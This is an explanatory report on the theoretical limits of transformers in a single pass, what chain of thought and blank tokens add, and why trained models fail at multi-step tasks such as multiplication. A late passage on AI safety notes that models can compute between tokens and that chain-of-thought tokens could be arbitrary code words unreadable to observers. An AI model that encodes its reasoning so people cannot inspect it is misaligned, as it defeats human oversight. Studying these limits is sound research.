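# Theoretical limits of transformers on compositional reasoning, and what chain of thought adds

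## What a transformer can compute in a single pass

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, produces text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it runs through the same fixed number of processing stages, however long the question is. One run through these stages is called a single pass. Many problems, such as following a chain of family relations or tracking objects as people move them, take more steps as they get longer. Theorists have used the mathematics of computation to work out which of these problems no transformer can solve in a single pass. Their results concern expressivity, which is what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights (the network's internal numbers). Learnability, which is what training on examples actually leads a network to compute, is a separate matter. A model can compute a good deal more if it writes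 out intermediate steps and reads them back before it answers, a practice called chain of thought. Because a chain of thought consists of many single passes, this report covers the single pass first.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Each layer then turns the whole sequence of vectors into a new sequence of the same length, which becomes the input to the next layer.

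Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the standard definition, in which the layer computes three vectors from each incoming one: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the layer takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j, which gives one score per position. It converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, then averages the values using those weights. Several of these units, called heads, work in parallel. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. In decoders, the models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. A single pass is one run through all the layers, which produces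 one token.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a 32-layer model uses the same 32 layers for a ten-word question and a ten-thousand-word one. The longer question requires more computation, because there are more positions and each has more positions to draw on. But each layer can process all positions in parallel, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

### A ladder of circuit classes

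The Boolean circuit, a model of computation from complexity theory, fits this situation well. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of some bits (AND, OR, NOT, or a majority vote). Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures the time a circuit takes if all its gates work in parallel. Since a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, a problem with inputs of every length requires a circuit family, with one circuit for each length n. Theorists usually require the family to be uniform, meaning that one simple program can generate the circuit for any n. Without that condition, a family could solve uncomputable problems by having the answers built into its circuits.

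Five classes of problems matter here. Each contains the one above it.

| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with majority gates | Are more than half of the input bits 1? |
| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates, with depth proportional to the logarithm of n | Is a given formula of nested ANDs, ORs and NOTs true? |
| L | Algorithms whose working memory is proportional to the logarithm of n | Does a path join two points in a network of two-way streets? |
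| NL | The same, with the ability to guess correctly | The same question with one-way streets |
| P | Algorithms that run in polynomial time | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |

Each of the last four examples is complete for its class, meaning that a simple translation converts any other problem in the class into it. If one of them turned out to belong to a lower class, so would every other problem in its class.

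### Why a single pass stays in TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that everything a transformer can compute in a single pass is in TC0. Its main assumption is log precision, meaning that each value inside the network is stored in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. That is enough bits to point to any position in the text, but too few to pack the whole text into one value. Log precision is a compromise between infinite precision and a fixed number of bits. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything computable relied on infinite precision. With a fixed number of bits, attention cannot even average over a long enough text, because the weights all round down to zero (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*).

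The proof rests on a lookup trick. A function whose input has only c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs. A circuit can list them all, with one AND gate to recognise each and one OR gate for each bit of the output. That takes depth 3 and polynomial size, and it works for any function whatever. The rest of the argument goes through a transformer's operations in order:

1. Turning a token and its position into a vector is a function of few bits, so a lookup of depth 3 does it.
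2. Comparing two positions to get an attention score is again a function of few bits. The circuit does this for all pairs at once, at depth 3.
3. Adding up n scores is different, since n numbers together have far too many bits for a lookup. Here the circuit needs gates that count. With them it can add n log-precision numbers (rounding as a computer would) at some constant depth, call it s.
4. Dividing each score by the total and multiplying by the vector at that position costs another lookup, depth 3.
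5. Adding up the n weighted vectors costs s again.
6. Combining the heads and applying the feed-forward network is a last lookup of depth 3.

Steps 2 to 6 make up one layer and have a total depth of 9 + 2s, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. For 32 layers, the depth is 291 + 64s. Longer inputs make the circuit wider but don't change its depth.

Lookups work for any function, so changing the formula for attention scores or the feed-forward network doesn't escape the bound as long as the numbers stay short. The bound is also close to tight. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers whose vectors may lengthen polynomially with the input can compute everything in TC0. Chain of thought gets past the bound by letting the model read its own earlier output, which breaks the argument.

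Merrill and Sabharwal suspected a general trade-off: processing all positions in parallel lets transformers train well on enormous amounts of text, but any equally parallel architecture should have similar limits. They called this speculative, but Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) found a second case in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. They proved the same TC0 bound for S4 and Mamba, two architectures that look sequential because they carry a running state from token to token. If a standard conjecture holds, a plain recurrent network, which actually updates its state one token at a time, can do things that neither they nor transformers can.

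### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and someone reads out a list of swaps. Swapping the first and third cups gives C B A D E, then swapping the third and fifth gives C B E D A, and then swapping the fourth and second gives C D E B A. A person following the list can easily say where cup A is after a thousand such swaps, since there are only 120 possible arrangements to keep in mind, but does so in a thousand successive steps.

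Many people working together can combine the shuffles faster. Each person combines one pair of adjacent shuffles into a single shuffle, then they combine the results in pairs, and so on until one shuffle remains. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which puts the problem in NC1. To be in TC0, the problem would have to be solvable in the same fixed number of rounds for lists of every length.

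David Barrington's 1989 theorem, which Merrill and colleagues apply to neural networks, makes that unlikely. It implies that tracking five cups is NC1-complete. For example, any logical formula can be translated into a list of shuffles whose final arrangement shows whether the formula is true. If a fixed-depth threshold circuit could track the cups, such circuits could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

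Tracking four cups avoids this difficulty. Their 24 rearrangements form a solvable group, which means they can be broken down into a few stages within which the order of the moves makes no difference. Each stage then only requires counting. For example, a lamp that starts off is on if its switch has been flipped an odd number of times. Threshold gates can do this counting, so tracking four cups is in TC0. Five cups also have an odd-or-even stage, but the 60 rearrangements that remain after it form the smallest group that can't be broken down into such stages.

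The structure of the toy cup problem also appears in ordinary tasks. Merrill and colleagues find it in Python programs that swap list entries, in stories where people trade coins, and in chess games where each move is given only by its starting and target squares.

Directed graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links, is a second problem that theorists believe a transformer cannot solve in a single pass. It matters for reasoning because rules of the form "if A then B" make up such a network, and a conclusion follows if a path leads to it. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives a simpler argument than the one based on circuits. A program can carry out a transformer's whole computation in logarithmic memory by recomputing earlier layers as needed, so a transformer that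 solved connectivity would show that L = NL, which theorists believe is false.

Threshold circuits of fixed depth, the class TC0, can multiply long numbers. In the school method, all the products of single digits can be computed at once, and such circuits can then add up the resulting list of shifted numbers. Even the product of n numbers of n bits each is in TC0, by a 2001 result of William Hesse that Merrill and colleagues cite. Peng and colleagues list multiplication as an example of circuit evaluation, a P-complete problem, and think their theorem goes far towards explaining why language models do badly at it. But the P-complete problem is to evaluate whatever circuit the input contains, while multiplication needs only one known circuit for each length, so the failures of trained models on long multiplication need some other explanation.

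### How much rests on a conjecture

Transformers provably stay in TC0, but the cups problem lies outside TC0 only if TC0 ≠ NC1, which is a conjecture. The other problems require weaker assumptions. A transformer cannot solve connectivity in a single pass if TC0 ≠ NL, or circuit evaluation if TC0 ≠ P. Both assumptions follow from TC0 ≠ NC1 because the classes are nested. Nobody has proved even the weakest of the three, TC0 ≠ P. Kolaitis and Sengupta described it as an open question in August 2026, which means that TC0 ≠ NC1 was also unproved then.

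In October 2026, AI-written proofs refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which many other hardness results had relied on since 1999. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n variables, takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes an algorithm that runs faster than every bound of this form, though still far slower than polynomial time. AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, followed in November. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the October result, 95% after it and 96% after the November one.

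None of this directly affects the limits on transformers, which never relied on the exponential time hypothesis. That hypothesis concerned how slow the best algorithms for 3-SAT must be. Fortnow still counted P versus NP as open on December 3 in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), and neither he nor Aaronson reports a proof that TC0 and NC1 are different or equal. The conjecture that they differ therefore appears to remain unproved and unrefuted in December 2026. If someone refuted it, the upper bound on transformers would still hold, but the cups problem would fall within it.

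### Limits that need no conjecture

Another method counts the bits that have to travel from one part of the input to another. It gives weaker limits but needs no assumptions about complexity classes. Peng and colleagues apply it to function composition, which means looking something up and then looking up the result. For example, a prompt might state that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771, among many similar facts about other people. Answering when Frédéric Chopin's father was born requires combining these two facts.

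The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace has the list of fathers, Faye has the list of birthdays, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can send just the father's name. Faye doesn't know which name will matter, so she has to send her entire list, and a list that assigns one of n values to each of n names takes n log n bits. If she sends fewer, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't answer a question whose answer depends on which list she has.

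A single attention layer is in this position. At the question, it computes a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums over all the tokens, so the birthday list contributes only its share of each sum. With H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number, that share is H(d + 1)p bits. If there are n names and n log n exceeds this figure, the layer must sometimes be wrong. For example, a layer with 32 heads and 128 numbers per head at 16 bits each has 66,048 bits, which n log n exceeds at about 5,300 names. With twice as many names and random lists, the theorem implies that the layer answers at least 18% of questions incorrectly.

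This number is concrete and not absurd, but it applies to only one layer. With two layers, the first can fetch the father's name and the second can use it to find the birthday. Peng and colleagues also concede that composition plays a smaller part in the proof than it seems. The proof does not count Grace's message, so the real obstacle is looking up an entry when the position that must answer does not yet hold the name to look up.

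Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the method to decoders with any fixed number of layers. Their task is a chain of L lookups, each using the result of the one before. The task is hard when the list needed last comes first in the prompt. In a decoder, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vectors for that list cannot depend on which entry will be needed. They prove that L layers fail whenever Hdp is at most n^(1/16^L), where n is now the length of the prompt. A very small network with L + 1 layers succeeds, and so does a single layer that can write down intermediate results.

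This is a strong theoretical result, the first proof without conjectures that an extra layer gives a decoder something that moderate extra width cannot. But it is almost no use as a guide to real models. For two layers, the threshold is the 256th root of n, which is about 1.06 for a million-token prompt. The network in the example above has Hdp = 65,536, so if it were cut down to two layers, the theorem would first apply at a prompt of roughly 10^1,233 tokens.

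The proof also requires that information flow only from earlier positions to later ones. Encoders, in which every position can draw on every other, solve the same task with a number of layers proportional to log L. Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable limit for encoders would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits, of the kind theorists still need to prove TC0 ≠ NC1.

### If depth may grow

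All of these limits assume a fixed number of layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. These are looped transformers, which run a block of middle layers repeatedly, about log n times for an input of n tokens. They can track the cups by combining shuffles in pairs, round after round. They can also solve directed connectivity. The first round finds all pairs of points joined by a path of at most two steps, and each later round doubles that maximum length. They cannot solve circuit evaluation or the other P-complete problems unless NC = P, which would mean that every problem in P parallelises extremely well.

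Widening the network polynomially still leaves it in TC0, as does allowing it a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens.

The same constructions show that an ordinary 32-layer transformer, with suitable weights, can track cups correctly through 64 shuffles and solve connectivity on any network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, it can handle 262,144 shuffles and 2.1 billion points. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 shuffles because it skips a rounding step in the paper's formula.) For connectivity on n points, the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion.

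The paper also reports training networks on the 60-element core of the cup problem, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. For each network size, it measures how many shuffles the best network could track with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the paper's construction, so on this task, at least, training found a solution nearly as efficient in its use of layers as the theoretical one. Adding width helped much less than adding layers. By the fitted curves, a six-layer network tracks about 23 shuffles at width 512 and about 30 at width 1,024, while a 24-layer network at width 512 tracks over 300.

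If the conjecture is right, a problem can lie outside TC0 and still be solvable by a fixed network at every length anyone cares about. The limit implies that each network fails on some input beyond some length, but it doesn't establish what that length is or how many inputs are affected. Once there is a maximum length, the number of possible inputs is finite, a big enough circuit can store all the answers, and the distinctions between the classes vanish. Strobl and colleagues defend the study of unbounded inputs on the grounds that the maximum keeps rising in practice and that some theoretical difficulties appear even at short lengths. Their example is parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which trained transformers failed to learn on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. But parity is a poor example of the TC0 bound, because it is the light-switch problem, which is well inside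 TC0. Peng and colleagues point to transformers that compute it reliably for all practical purposes, so suitable weights exist and training did not find them.

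## What chain of thought adds in principle

A model that writes out intermediate steps runs one pass for every token, and each pass can use everything the model has written so far. The number of layers still limits what a single pass can compute. But once the model has written down a result that took all its layers to compute, the first layer of the next pass can use it. Theorists measure how much this helps by counting decoding steps, each of which generates one token.

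### Steps as a budget

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) treats a transformer as a function that takes a string of tokens and returns the next token. Each decoding step applies this function to the current string and appends the resulting token. On an input of n tokens, the model may take t(n) steps, and the last token it produces is its answer. CoT(t(n)) is the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve within t(n) steps.

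Their yardstick is the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a sequential computer. It has a finite set of internal states and one or more tapes divided into cells. At each move it reads the cell under its tape head, writes a symbol there, shifts the head one cell left or right and enters a new state, all according to a fixed table. TIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that such a machine can solve in about t(n) moves, and SPACE(s(n)) is the class it can solve with about s(n) cells of tape. Merrill and Sabharwal prove three inclusions:

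- TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))
- CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)
- CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors

Under the first result, a transformer needs about as many tokens as a Turing machine needs steps. The other two hold because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer. It can store the t(n) written tokens and recompute each pass from scratch, since a single pass needs only logarithmic working memory. Alternatively, it can store all the keys and values, and then each of the n + t(n) passes takes at most n + t(n) comparisons of short numbers.

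If the number of steps is proportional to log n, the memory bound puts every solvable problem in L. The model still can't decide directed connectivity unless L = NL, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which so few steps would help. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple reason to expect that they don't help with any problem outside TC0. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20. If each written token is 0 or 1, there are only about a million possible chains. A circuit can try them all in parallel, keep the one whose every token matches what the transformer would have written, and read off its answer. This adds only a constant to the circuit's depth.

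With linearly many steps, there are far too many chains for that method to work. The transformer can then solve anything that a Turing machine solves in linear time, including every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one left-to-right pass. Tracking five cups takes such a machine with 120 states. Linearly many steps give at most linear memory and roughly quadratic time.

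With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial, so the upper and lower bounds coincide. As far as Merrill and Sabharwal knew, this was the first exact match between a class of transformers and a standard complexity class. But they concede that polynomially many passes through a large model are probably intractable in practice. Their method for deciding directed connectivity takes about n² steps, which is a million tokens for a graph that takes 1,000 tokens to describe.

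### A Turing machine written out in tokens

To prove the first inclusion, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that imitates a given Turing machine at one token per move. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the tape head moved. The model never writes out the whole tape, so each pass has to reconstruct the relevant cell from the record of past moves:

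1. Attention averages all past movements, with +1 for right and −1 for left, which gives the position of the tape head.
2. Attention then picks out the most recent earlier step at which the tape head stood on the same cell.
3. The token from that step contains the symbol now in the cell. If there was no such step, the cell is blank. (For the input tape, attention fetches the input token at that position instead.)
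4. A feed-forward network looks up the next move from the state and the symbol, and the model writes that move as its next token.

Suppose the tape head starts on cell 0, moves right three times and then left twice. The movements add up to +1, so it stands on cell 1. It last left cell 1 on its second move, so the second token records what the cell contains.

Step 2 is difficult because attention computes averages, not sums. Cell 1 becomes 1/5 after five moves and 1/50 after fifty. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the divisor with layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers that shifts a vector to have mean zero and rescales it to a fixed length. For cell x at step i, the model forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and rescales it to length 1. They call the result the layer-norm hash. For cell 3, the vector is (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) at step 10 and (0.06, 0.02, −0.06, −0.02) at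 step 50. After rescaling, both are (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22).

The dot product of two hashes is 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 otherwise, so it can serve as the attention score. Cell 3 scores 1 against itself, 0.997 against cell 4 and 0.990 against cell 2. If the tape head has visited a cell several times, a small bonus for recency breaks the tie in favor of the latest visit. The bonus must be smaller than the gap between the scores for the same cell and a neighboring cell, and this gap shrinks with the fourth power of the position. Cells 100 and 101 score about 0.999999995 against each other. Log precision is enough to tell them apart, since it allows more digits for longer inputs. In BF16, the 16-bit number format that Llama 2 uses according to Li and colleagues, the score would round to exactly 1.

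The construction departs from ordinary transformers in three ways. First, it uses saturated attention, which divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and gives the others none, whereas ordinary attention gives every token some weight. Second, it uses strict causal masking, so each position draws only on earlier positions, not on itself. Otherwise, the search for the last visit would return the current step. Third, it uses projected pre-norm, which lets a layer normalise a chosen part of a vector, such as the four numbers above, instead of the whole vector. The upper bounds need none of these assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention and log precision can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be as long as needed, so saturated attention, at least, doesn't seem essential.

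### Cups and circuits

Tracking the five cups requires a much simpler construction, because the whole arrangement fits into one token. For the three swaps in the earlier example, the model writes C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A. In each pass, it reads the arrangement from the latest token, uses attention to fetch the next swap from the list, and looks up the result in a table covering the 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps. A thousand swaps take a thousand such tokens and one more for the answer, but the number of layers stays the same however long the list is.

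Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for circuits. If a circuit with T(n) gates solves a problem, then a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in about T(n) steps, even if it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The transformer writes the value of one gate per token. The position vector at each step specifies the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs, so attention fetches the two values and a feed-forward network combines them. The circuit's depth doesn't matter, because the next pass can read the values already written as easily as the original input.

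Because the position vectors contain the circuit, this construction needs a different transformer for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's works at every length. But it gives a gap between transformers with and without chain of thought that doesn't depend on a conjecture. Li and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of bits per number, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Parity is provably outside AC0, but a transformer with a linear chain can solve it by writing "odd" or "even" after each bit.

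In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used circuit complexity to argue that bounded-depth transformers cannot directly answer certain basic arithmetic and equation problems. They also showed that a chain of thought makes these problems solvable.

Li and colleagues trained small networks of 1 to 12 layers on the cups problem, repeated squaring modulo a prime, and circuit evaluation, and shallower ones on addition modulo a fixed number. Some networks were trained on the answers alone, some on chains of thought that the researchers had designed, and some with "hints", where they had to predict the same intermediate results but did not receive them as input. The hints control for the possibility that a chain helps only by supplying more information during training.

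On the cups problem, networks trained on answers alone reached 100% accuracy at length 3, except for the one-layer network, which reached 72%. From length 6 to length 36, every network scored between 20% and 23%, about what random guessing from 1 to 5 would give. On repeated squaring, the 12-layer network fell from 52% at length 6 to 11% at length 126. With chain of thought, networks with more than some small number of layers could solve all three serial problems, even though a chain counted as correct only if every token in it was right. Chain of thought also beat hints on all three, and the improvement was largest for shallow networks.

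This fits the theory, but the TC0 limit probably doesn't explain the failures at length 6. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, trained six-layer networks tracked about 23 shuffles of the closely related 60-arrangement puzzle. Li and colleagues' networks also did no better than chance on parity at length 15 when they learned from answers alone, even though parity is well inside TC0. On the similar task of addition modulo 7, hints were enough for shallow networks to do well at moderate lengths without a chain. So some of the chain's benefit in these experiments must have come from making the task easier to learn.

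### How many steps a problem needs

If steps are like running time, a larger budget should always make more problems solvable. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved this for essentially the same idealised transformers, without relying on any conjecture. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n steps and any ε > 0, CoT(r(n)) is strictly smaller than CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)). For example, transformers can solve some problems in about n^1.01 steps that they can't solve in about n.

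A coarse version follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds and the time hierarchy theorem, which says that Turing machines can solve more problems if they have more time. If transformers could solve the same problems in t(n) steps as in t(n)^9, then Turing machines would gain nothing between t(n)³ and t(n)^9 moves, which is false. Le and colleagues sharpen this by padding the input. Suppose that n steps were as good as n². Take any problem that a transformer can solve in n³ steps, and add blanks to each input of m tokens until its length is about N = m^1.5. Since m³ is about N², the padded problem can be solved in about N² steps, and so by assumption in N steps. A transformer that receives the original input can write the blanks itself and then run the N-step procedure. This takes on the order of m^1.5 steps in total, which is less than m² for large m, so n² steps would be as good as n³.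 By the same argument, n³ steps would be as good as n⁴, and so on up to n^9, which contradicts the coarse version.

The usual way to prove a hierarchy theorem is to build a machine that simulates every weaker machine and gives the opposite answer. Le and colleagues avoid this because there is no clean way to define a transformer that takes another transformer as input and runs it. Their proof is by contradiction, so it doesn't identify a problem that needs the extra steps, and it doesn't apply to budgets below n.

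*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain lengths for particular problems, assuming that each attention head takes its value from exactly one position. Under this assumption, parity needs a number of steps proportional to the length of the string, so writing the running parity after each bit is optimal up to a constant factor. Every regular language needs either no chain or one of linear length. Multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a path exists in a network also need chains at least proportional in length to the size of the problem, and the paper gives chains that come within logarithmic factors of these minimums.

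The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Each value in the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing those few bits as well determines every token of the chain and the answer, while most of the input is still unfixed. Such a short chain therefore can't compute parity, which is undetermined as long as even one bit is unfixed. The same argument doesn't rule out problems such as checking whether all bits are 1, where a single 0 determines the answer.

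These minimums hold only for this strict form of attention, but the parity minimum also seems realistic for trained networks, which seldom learn to compute the parity of long strings in a single pass. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits with chains that contained only every k-th running parity. The networks succeeded for k up to about 3, so they could skip only some steps. Two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote chains that grew at least linearly with the input length.

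Running many short chains in parallel doesn't always match one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (2025) presents a graph reasoning task where even slightly shorter chains need many more independent runs to reach the same accuracy, and the advantage of length can be exponential.

### Blank tokens

A longer text gives a model more positions to compute with, whatever the tokens are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) isolate this effect in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* by appending blank tokens to the input and running a single pass. With polynomially many blanks and saturated attention, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

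Each blank can handle a separate case. To find whether any two positions in the input satisfy some condition, a transformer can use n² blanks to check one pair of positions each, and attention can then count how many pairs passed. An input of 1,000 tokens needs a million blanks, but the network can process them all at once because they are fixed in advance. However, the number of sequential steps doesn't grow, because no result from the last layer returns to the first. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no polynomial number of blanks lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers track five cups through lists of every length.

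More depth has to come from repeating layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that padded transformers that repeat a block of layers on the order of (log n)^d times can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, the class that threshold circuits of that depth can solve. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), depth and numerical precision are the major factors in what padded transformers can compute. With a constant number of bits per number, these transformers are limited to the corresponding classes without majority gates.

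Blanks can still help within these limits. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that decoder-only transformers cannot express the inverse permutation task, but can once the input includes meaningless scratch tokens. The paper conjectures that a model's "thinking" tokens may sometimes help in the same way, even without meaningful content. One known way blanks help is by letting a decoder imitate an encoder, because positions after the input can draw on all of it.

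Blanks help less in experiments than in theory. Amiri and colleagues found that rows of dots helped much less on parity than real intermediate results, even when there were many more dots than input bits. A transformer with suitable weights could solve parity even without the dots, so the difference comes from the weights that training produced. Li and colleagues cite an older experiment in which a model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately.

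### What the theorems leave open

The constructions show that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, this does not imply that training will lead a model to use its steps well. They also note that their upper bounds limit what a model can learn, since training cannot find weights that don't exist. The weights of the transformer that imitates a Turing machine come from a proof, not from training. Li and colleagues designed the chains in their experiments, so the networks had to learn how to carry out each step but not which steps to write.

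AI safety researchers also cite the limits on a single pass. If a model with a fixed number of layers cannot do long serial computations in one pass, it has to do them through the tokens it writes, where people could in principle inspect them. For problems such as the five cups, this argument depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. Even if the conjecture is true, a model can do a fair amount of computation between tokens. A network with many layers can track dozens of shuffles before it writes anything, and a looped network can add depth without writing more tokens.

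The theorems also don't require the tokens to be readable. In the cups example, the model could replace arrangements like C B A D E with 120 arbitrary words, one for each arrangement, and the procedure would work just as well. Someone who didn't know which word stood for which arrangement would see a list of unrelated words.

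## How trained models handle multi-step tasks, and how errors build up

Suitable weights exist for many multi-step tasks, but training may not find them, and a model that has learned a procedure may still make mistakes when carrying it out. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied both failures in GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of early 2023. They concluded that the models solved multi-step problems by matching them to pieces of problems from training, without learning the general method. They also argued that small errors at each step would add up until any such model failed on long enough problems.

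### Three tasks and their computation graphs

Dziri and colleagues compare the difficulty of problems by drawing each run of an algorithm as a computation graph. Each value is a node, with arrows from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which means writing 3 and carrying 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The problem's reasoning depth is the length of the longest path through the graph. Here that path has four steps, from 9 through 63, 6 and 34 to 343. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider.

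The first of the three tasks was multiplying numbers with up to five digits. The second was a logic grid puzzle, where clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives in each house and what they own. The third was to choose numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing any two that are adjacent. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5. Dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored answers to smaller versions of the problem, solves the third task in one pass from the end of the list and another to read off the choices.

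Without training on the tasks, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to near zero on the largest problems. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they trained it further, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers, up to sizes such as three digits by three and four digits by two. GPT-3 became almost perfect on held-out problems of these sizes but failed on larger ones. Results were similar on the other two tasks.

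Written steps didn't help with larger problems either. After fine-tuning on full solutions to problems of up to three digits by two, GPT-3 was again almost perfect on the sizes in its training data and failed on larger ones. Some networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, so Dziri and colleagues kept training well past that point, for 60 passes through the answer-only data and 40 through the written solutions. The two runs cost $90,000 and brought no improvement on larger problems.

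Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can express all three tasks. Multiplication, for example, is in TC0. The failures therefore concern what GPT-3 learned, and networks trained on short problems commonly fail on longer ones.

### Matching patterns or multiplying?

Even when models got a product wrong, they often got its first and last digits right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and knowing the first digits of both numbers removes about 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. A network can learn these shortcuts without learning the steps in between.

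The main evidence for what Dziri and colleagues call "linearized subgraph matching" comes from how often parts of a problem's computation graph appeared in the training data. They counted these appearances for the part leading to each value in a model's written working. In multiplication and dynamic programming, the counts were significantly higher for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong.

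This is only a correlation, and some of it may come from how matches are counted. The training data contain only correct working. If a match requires the same values, as the definition suggests, then a wrong step matches nothing in training, and neither does any later value that depends on it. Wrong answers would therefore tend to score lower even if the model had learned the general method and made a slip. A model that used the general method might also be more reliable on steps that appeared more often in training.

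A second piece of evidence comes from multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size the model had not trained on. Of the correct answers, 82.3% came with at least one wrong step in the written working, so those answers didn't simply follow from the written steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model remembered many products from its original training. But there are 810,000 products of this size, so the model may instead have worked out part of the answer directly from the question.

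Memorisation seems to matter less in larger models. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) compared the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on multiplication with frequency statistics from a large collection of web text. The correlation fell from 0.27 in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.04 in the largest (72 billion). The larger models' mistakes also looked more like slips in long multiplication. For 34 × 29, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 1006 instead of 986.

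### Why training misses multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of small networks to find out why they fail at multiplication. They trained transformers with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. A network trained only on questions and answers got under 1% of products right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better.

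The same two-layer design reached 100% when trained with a method called implicit chain of thought. Training starts with examples that include the written working. The researchers then remove a few more tokens of the working at each stage, until only the question and the answer remain. The trained network writes only the answer, which shows that two layers are enough and that ordinary training had failed to find the solution.

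The middle digits of the product were the hardest to learn. In 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the tens digit is 0 and 1 carries over to the hundreds column, which becomes 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. With four-digit numbers, a middle column can have four such products, plus a carry that depends on every column to its right. Under ordinary training, the network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third lowest, but it never learned the other four. In the successful network, the first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions, and the second layer collects the products for each column.

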